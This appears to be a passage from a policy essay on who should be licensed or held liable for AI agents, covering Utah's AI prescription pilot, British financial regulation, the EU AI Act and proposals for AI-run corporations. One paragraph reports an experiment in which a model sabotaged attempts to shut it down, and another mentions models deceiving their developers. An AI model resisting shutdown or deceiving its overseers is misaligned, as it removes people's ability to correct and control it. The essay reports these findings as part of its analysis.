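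It is harder to say whether the ban made anyone safer. Waymo has found in its published safety analyses that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. If that holds on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. But an overall average is weak evidence of how the cars behave in construction zones, and the DMV had already tried milder measures.

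### AI prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI agent made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state licensed neither the agent nor the company. Instead, it agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as Doctronic kept to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It cannot change a dose, start a new treatment or handle controlled substances.

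The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and patients keep their right to sue. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is issued under a human doctor's licence. Before treating patients, companies in the scheme must have insurance for harm caused by AI or set aside their own money to cover it.

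This is close to the arrangement for English law firms, and it has the same weakness. In the first phase a doctor approves every renewal. In the second a doctor reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third only a random sample, so the doctor's name will still be on prescriptions that no person has looked at. No court has had to decide whether the company will bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has, and Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the answer is unclear.

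The first results are encouraging but thin. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they imply roughly the following:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought |
|---|---|
| Recommended 720 renewals | The first doctor approved 655. A second doctor looked at the other 65 and supported most of them, which left about 22 that neither doctor approved |
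| Referred 280 requests to a doctor | Doctors agreed with 193 referrals and thought 87 were too cautious |

If the AI had been working alone, those 22 patients would have received their drugs. The true number could be higher or lower. The second doctor apparently saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so nobody knows how many of the 655 approvals a second doctor would have questioned. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it didn't ask a patient about dizziness, a doctor reading the file might make the same mistake. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

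The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, and complained that they had learned of it only once it was running. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that officials could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but it didn't excuse leaving out the board that licenses doctors.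 The office and the board have since formed a working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to ask for strong safeguards.

Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after it started. The office has also made the next phase harder to reach. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, so 250 blood-pressure prescriptions could have qualified it to renew antidepressants. It now needs 250 in each group of drugs. The office dates Doctronic's first term from October 2025 to October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision.

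A second company, Nolla Health, has permission for its AI to write first prescriptions, but only for acne creams and similar treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will issue prescriptions itself and doctors will check them afterwards. If a patient suffers a severe reaction, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve every prescription, without waiting for an official to order it.

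### Should medical AI have its own licence?

Some people want to go further and license medical AI as if it were a practitioner. The Cicero Institute's model bill would create a separate board to do so. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025 but not passed, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises the opposite proposal, which would leave the algorithm unlicensed and require the organisations that develop and deploy it to test its accuracy, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm.

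Utah's phases resemble a doctor's training, with close supervision first and more independence later. But a doctor remains the same person after qualifying, while a company can alter its AI system after it has been tested. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. The 91 per cent approval rate would then apply only to the earlier version. A practitioner's licence for AI would therefore have to lapse, or at least require a new test, after every significant change.

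A state's permission may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's approval. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene over prescription renewals. That is a choice by current officials, and a patient's lawyer may still argue that the system needed approval.

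### Named executives in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and now covers most financial firms.

The firm still holds the licence, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must also approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what each one is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can pursue the manager whose statement covers that part of the business. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped this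 in 2016.

The case of the British bank TSB is the most relevant to AI because it concerned software. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system run by a sister company, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, and in December 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. The PRA found that he had done too little to make sure the supplier was ready, although he had not built the system.

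The bank's fine was almost 600 times Abarca's, which seems about right when the firm has the primary duty and the manager a residual one. Abarca also had real authority over the project, unlike a solicitor who can't change the debt agent's settings. The FCA's rules forbid a firm to pay such a fine for its manager, so the manager bears the penalty himself. However, the penalty took five years, which is a long delay.

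Cases like this are rare. The best-known earlier one, a £642,430 fine on the Barclays chief executive Jes Staley in 2018, was for his own attempt to unmask a whistleblower rather than a failure of the bank's systems. Fines could be rare because managers have become more careful or because cases are hard to prove. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, like the compliance officers the SRA interviewed, and the regulators had no comparable firms outside the regime.

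The regulators have not created a senior manager role for AI. When they asked the industry about AI in 2022, most respondents thought existing arrangements were enough. The FCA confirmed in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI could harm customers. Managers need to know this because "reasonable steps" has a fairly clear meaning when a bank changes supplier, but it's much less clear how many test cases an executive should demand before an AI agent starts giving advice.

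Financial regulators can stop a dangerous firm without first fining it. In June 2020, after the German payments company Wirecard collapsed, the FCA ordered its British subsidiary to stop all regulated business. The order took effect at once, but people whose prepaid cards and banking apps relied on the company couldn't get at their money for several days, a more serious disruption than the slower route Waymo's passengers had to take.

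### Crashes are easier to count than bad advice

The table compares the four schemes. The British rules for cars are those that will apply once the Act is fully in force.

| | Cars in Britain | Cars in California | AI prescribing in Utah | Finance in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the licence? | The self-driving entity, plus an operator if nobody in the car is in charge | The company | The doctor; the company has only a temporary agreement | The firm, whose senior managers also need approval |
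| What must the human do? | Take over when the car asks | Nothing | Approve every prescription at first, then check some afterwards | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches |
| Who pays for harm? | The insurer, which can reclaim the money from whoever was at fault | The company or its insurer | Probably the company or its insurer, but the doctor's share is unclear | The firm; managers pay their own fines |
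| What can the regulator do quickly? | Restrict or suspend the authorisation | Restrict or suspend the permit | End the agreement at any time, for any reason | Restrict or stop the firm's business |

Regulators find company licences easiest to use when they can see the failures. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 100 crashes a year and the regulator hears about nine in ten. If the number of crashes doubles, the regulator's count rises from 90 to 180, which is too large a rise to be chance. Now suppose an AI adviser harms 100 clients a year and one in 50 of them complains. If the harm doubles, complaints rise from two to four. But even if the advice got no worse, chance alone would produce four or more complaints in about one year in seven, so a regulator that restricted the company over four complaints might well be penalising it for random variation.

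Self-driving cars can also be compared with human drivers, whose crashes insurers and the police have counted for decades. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often solicitors give bad advice. Utah gets round this by comparing its AI with doctors, but doctors often disagree with each other, and so do lawyers. If a client takes a lawyer's advice to settle a £10,000 claim for £6,000, nobody will find out what a judge would have awarded.

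Waymo also runs its own fleet, so one order to the company changed what every Waymo in California did. But if 40 debt-recovery companies rent the same faulty agent, restricting one leaves the other 39 sending the same letters.

Financial requirements matter because a company that could never pay for the harm it causes, like the debt-recovery company, has little incentive to prevent it. Banks must hold capital, California requires proof that a company can pay $5 million, and Utah requires insurance or the equivalent. These rules would be easy to copy for companies that give legal advice, but insurance pays only when someone makes a claim.

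The debt agent's work falls between driving and advice. The SRA could use the ledger to count demands sent to customers who had already paid, almost as easily as the DMV counts cars in construction zones, but no ledger shows whether the joiner should have settled. The SRA could therefore authorise the agent task by task, as Britain plans to authorise cars road by road, and let it send reminders alone while a solicitor still approved settlements. Similarly, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test an AI system the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. For legal advice, a regulator would also have to consider how likely anyone is to notice a wrong answer.

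## Should the licence fall on the deployer, the developer or the agent?

Waymo both builds its driving system and runs the taxis, so California never had to choose between the developer and the deployer. With most AI agents, these are different companies. Suppose a large AI company developed a language model, a software company turned it into a debt-collection agent, and the debt-recovery company and 39 of its competitors rent that agent. The agent then sends a letter threatening to sue a customer who has already paid by standing order. A regulator could license either of the two developers, the debt-recovery company that deployed the agent, or perhaps the agent itself.

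### Who could have stopped the letter?

It depends on why the agent made the mistake. The table gives three possible causes.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software company's program discards standing orders, so the agent never sees the payment | The software company, by testing standing orders before it sold the agent |
| The debt-recovery company loads its bank data only on Fridays, and the agent wrote on a Thursday | The debt-recovery company, by loading the data every day |
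| The agent receives the right data, but the model overlooks the payment | The model company could make such errors rarer, and either of the others could add a check |

The debt-recovery company could have stopped the letter in all three cases by comparing each threat with that morning's bank statement. This is a good reason to license the deployer, because a check just before the letter goes out can catch a mistake wherever it began.

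The deployer also knows what the agent is for. The model company may not know that anyone is using its model to threaten people. The software company knows that its agent collects debts, but not what the joiner has agreed with a particular customer. The debt-recovery company chose the task, gave the agent permission to threaten court action, and put its name on the letter, so the customer knows whom to complain to.

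Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, makes a similar argument about who should have the final say over an AI system's important actions. The developer may understand the model best, but it does not know the deployer's contracts, local rules or approval procedures, and it does not bear most of the consequences. Wang calls the danger of giving it the final say "authority without consequence". In Wang's comparison of official guidance from five jurisdictions, the American, Singaporean and Japanese documents put more weight on the deployer, while the EU leans towards the developer.

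Wang works for a technology company and recommends a control system from Wang's earlier research, so the paper is partly advocacy. Official guidance is evidence of what governments prefer, not of what works. Even Wang would leave developers and their regulators to decide whether an exceptionally dangerous model should be released.

### What the deployer can't fix

The debt-recovery company can test the agent and switch it off, but it probably can't repair it, because it has no access to the model's internals and may not have the software company's code either. If the model company replaces the model overnight, the agent may behave differently even though the debt-recovery company has changed nothing.

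Making every deployer deal with a shared fault may also be wasteful. Suppose standing orders make one letter in 1,000 wrong, and each false demand does £100 of harm. A company that sends 2,000 letters a day, 250 days a year, sends 500 false demands and does £50,000 of harm a year. The 40 companies together do £2 million. If each spent £20,000 on its own check for standing orders, they would spend £800,000. The software company could correct its program once for, say, £50,000.

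Holding only the deployers liable might also lead to the cheaper solution. Each would rather pay the software company for a corrected version than build its own check, and £1,250 from each would cover the cost. But the deployers would have to know about the fault, and each sees only two false demands a day among 2,000 letters. They would also need some bargaining power. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience of software suppliers shifting risk management onto their users, who often have less control over the product.

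A regulator could supply some of that bargaining power. The SRA does not license the software company, but it could add a condition to all 40 law firms' licences that forbids them to use the faulty version. The software company would then lose money until it fixed the program. This would work less well against the model company, which might not notice the loss of 40 small customers.

Licensing the deployer also does not stop a small company from closing and reopening under another name. The developer may be just as small, so insurance and checks on owners would be necessary whichever held the licence.

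### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act places duties on all three companies. It calls developers "providers". The model company would be the provider of a general-purpose model, the software company the provider of an AI system, and the debt-recovery company the deployer.

The model company must document its model and pass information to the companies that build on it. If its model is among the most capable, it must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. It lists four risks that every such company should examine, all very different from a false demand for £800: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

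The software company would have the most to do if its agent counted as high-risk. It would need to manage risks throughout the agent's life and state the agent's accuracy in the instructions, which would help the debt-recovery company decide how much checking to do. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy means much for many agents, because their tasks have no single correct answer. Deciding whether to settle a claim is one such task, but whether a customer has paid has a correct answer, so the software company could measure how often the agent gets it wrong.

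The deployer has lighter duties under the Act, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system, but it can become a provider. Suppose the software company sells an agent that only writes reminders, and the debt-recovery company sets it to judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments. If that makes the system high-risk, the debt-recovery company takes on the provider's duties under Article 25(2), which the EU amended in June 2026. The software company must then help by supplying technical documents, explaining the agent's known weaknesses and giving access for testing.

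The software company does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A cautious supplier will presumably write that into every contract. A customer that ignores it would have the provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them. That may be fair to the customer, but it doesn't protect the people it lends to. The European Commission has tried to limit a related loophole. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, a disclaimer won't keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the supplier's other material suggests that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

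The Act would probably do little about the false demand, since the agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. None of the three companies would need a regulator's permission to operate it. The Act is more useful as a list of what each company should tell the others.

### Regulating the biggest developers

A US proposal would regulate the model developer as an organisation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. They estimated that five to ten American firms were working at this level.

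They prefer this to regulating particular models. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many larger ones but almost certainly fell below that threshold. A law based on a company's spending would go out of date more slowly. It could also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a spy stealing the company's methods or an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

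Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because an AI system needs constant monitoring after its release. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They leave open what the regulated companies should have to do. The options range from publishing safety information, to appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power stations.

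A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious among so few firms. Another objection is that the law would cover too few developers. If cheaper models became able to help people make biological weapons, regulating only the biggest spenders would not be enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

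Their proposal, unlike a law firm's licence, targets catastrophic risks, such as AI systems that deceive their developers or help to carry out large cyber attacks. A dangerous tendency of this kind may develop during training, and the model's users would have little chance of detecting it. The debt-recovery company can't see inside the model either, but it can count false demands. So it makes sense for the model company to answer for dangerous tendencies in the model and for the debt-recovery company, as deployer, to answer for the demands. Acting against only one of them would leave the other problem unsolved.

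Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against regulating every use of AI. They discuss a Texas bill that would have required companies to assess the impact of AI systems that could affect people's access to jobs or services. They argue that it might even have applied to an employer who advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert. Requiring a licence for every company that deployed an agent would be too broad in the same way, since a café should not need one to let an agent order its milk. Licensing deployers works better when only certain services, such as conducting litigation, require a licence, because the regulator then only has to deal with companies that could do serious harm.

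### Agents that people run at home

Some agents have no organisation in charge of them. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can now give broad tasks to agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes without asking permission, whereas an employee might first have to satisfy a risk or compliance department. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

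Suppose a woman asks her personal AI agent to recover £800 that she lent to a friend, and the agent threatens to take a different man with the same name to court. It would be absurd to require her to get a licence and appoint a compliance officer. But the man is no better off than if a firm's agent had threatened him.

The company that sold her the agent seems a better target. It could make the agent confirm a person's identity before threatening anyone, and could do this for all its customers at once. Similarly, under Britain's rules for self-driving cars, the person in the driver's seat will generally not be to blame for how the car drives itself. She should still answer for her own decisions, so it would be her fault if she told the agent to frighten somebody who owed her nothing.

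Even identifying the responsible company can be hard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one authorised the connection or who was behind it.

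### Should an agent have its own legal identity?

Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human or company that might have to answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, a group of AI processes that act together towards the same goals, so that the law can penalise the right agent.

They think thin identity is necessary but not enough. The person behind an agent may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful and wealthy owner can't watch every decision, since people use agents to avoid having to. They compare the owner to the employer of a shop worker who commits murder. It may be right to hold the employer liable if it could have prevented the crime, but nobody would want a legal system that could punish only the employer.

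Their solution is the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public register would list its owners, and the A-corp would sign everything it did with a secret digital key. The AI system holding the key could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. If one of those agents misused its permissions, the A-corp would still be liable.

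The threat of losing money is supposed to influence how the agents behave. An agent needs computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp has to pay for it. If a court takes the A-corp's money, its agents can do less, so the agent with the key would have a reason to choose and monitor its helpers carefully. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that do this badly to run out of money and disappear.

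Suppose the debt-collection agent ran an A-corp with £100,000, and each false demand cost it £100 in compensation. After 1,000 false demands, it would have no money left to operate. An agent that could foresee this might start checking for standing orders without being told to. This directly challenges the view that only people and companies can be deterred.

However, an agent that misses a standing order has failed to detect the customer's payment, not chosen to break the rules in pursuit of its goal. Compensation would help only if the agent detected the losses, worked out the cause and had the power to correct it. A capable agent might manage this, but so could the software company, which can already be sued.

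There is also little evidence yet about how agents would respond. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour when the legal penalties change. The simulation is a useful demonstration, but it is much simpler than running a business for years. They also cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. This suggests that the threat of shutdown can affect what some models do, but it could equally be a reason not to give them money.

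### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that they treat software as though it had feelings. They say their argument requires only that agents behave as if they pursue goals and adjust when costs change, whether or not they are conscious.

An agent might also behave well only until it had enough money and power to do serious harm. They reply that such an agent would try to acquire resources anyway, and that an A-corp would at least keep those resources where a court could see and seize them. But the resources stay within the court's reach only while the agent finds it worthwhile to remain in the system. They also accept that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, and suggest that governments could tax them and share out the proceeds.

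Limited liability is a more immediate problem. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the owners of an A-corp would normally lose no more than they had put into it. The debt-recovery company could put its agent in an A-corp with £10,000 and pay nothing more once a hundred victims had claimed £100 each. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when they have given a company too little money, but a victim owed £100 is unlikely to bring that kind of case. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance to pay claims against them.

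Hadfield also describes a more modest option, registering agents without making them legal persons. The law could require every agent to be publicly linked to a human or company that accepts legal papers on its behalf. Anyone doing business with the agent would have to check its registration, so a government could quickly cut off a dangerous agent by cancelling its registration. The customer who received the false demand couldn't refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, because the letter would already have arrived, but courts could refuse the agent's claims and banks could refuse to handle its payments.

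Registration would give the debt-recovery company's customers most of what they need from an agent's legal identity. They could find out who was behind a letter, and the SRA could find every firm using the same version of the agent. Registration also seems easier to undo than legal personhood.

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would replace the country's 1972 companies law and allow companies run by AI agents. The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

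The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the danger comes from granting personhood without registration. They criticise the Argentine bill because it requires automated companies to include "Automatizada" in their names but sets up no register of agents or digital keys.

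However, the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. A victim could recover more from the promoter than from an A-corp's limited funds, if the promoter has some money and the victim can find him.

### When two firms' agents cause harm together

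Licensing one company works less well when the harm comes from a combination of agents. Suppose the joiner's customer is a building firm with its own bookkeeping agent. The debt agent asks for £800, and the bookkeeping agent replies "payment scheduled", meaning the bank will send it on Friday. The debt agent treats this as an admission that the money is overdue and threatens to sue. The bookkeeping agent has instructions to settle legal threats immediately, so it pays at once. The bank still sends the scheduled payment on Friday, so the building firm pays twice even though each agent followed its instructions.

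Each firm might miss this fault when testing its own agent. Reid and colleagues explain that some such failures can't be traced to a single agent, and that investigators may have to reconstruct what happened from several organisations' records. Those records will be hard to combine if each firm logs different things.

It helps if the agents meet on a platform with common rules. The platform's operator could require every agent to use "scheduled" and "overdue" in the same way, keep one log of all their messages, and expel a firm whose agent caused trouble. A regulator could also license the operator. On the open internet, where nobody sets common rules, each firm has to protect itself. The debt-recovery company could bar its agent from treating another agent's message as an admission until a person or a bank record had confirmed it.

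The building firm should not have to work out which agent was more at fault before it gets its £800 back. The debt-recovery company has the extra money and can return it at once. If the confusion had caused further losses, the company's insurer could cover them first and then claim a share from anyone else responsible, as insurers will do for self-driving cars in Britain.

### Whom would each proposal license?

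In the case of the three companies, the main proposals would have quite different results.

| Approach | Who would need a licence or registration | What it would do about the false demand |
|---|---|---|
| English law-firm rules | The debt-recovery company | The SRA could fine it or restrict what the agent does |
| EU AI Act | None of the three would need a licence, though all could have duties | Probably little, unless the agent was high-risk |
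| Ball and Ramakrishnan | The model company, if it spent enough | Almost nothing, because the proposal is about catastrophic risks |
| Arbel and colleagues | An A-corp, which the debt-recovery company would probably own | The customer could claim against the A-corp's assets |
| Hadfield's register | The agent, linked to a company or person | The customer could find out whom to sue, and the state could cancel the registration |

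The model company could most easily afford to pay the customer, but two of the three possible causes are not its fault. The software company may be at fault but have little money. The debt-recovery company must carry insurance while it is a licensed law firm, so it is the most practical one to pay first. It should then be able to recover the money from the software company if the program was to blame. If their contract limits the software company's liability to £5,000, the debt-recovery company will bear most of the £50,000 a year itself, and the software company will have little reason to improve. The SRA could bar firms from accepting such a low limit for an agent that threatens people with court.

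For ordinary services, then, the deployer seems the right company to license first. The case for also licensing the software company grows with the number of firms that depend on it. If two firms used its agent, the SRA could leave them to demand a better product. If 40 did, the SRA could put the same condition on each firm's licence. If 4,000 did, banning a faulty version might stop much of the country's debt collection overnight, so the SRA would have good reason to inspect the software company before a ban was needed.
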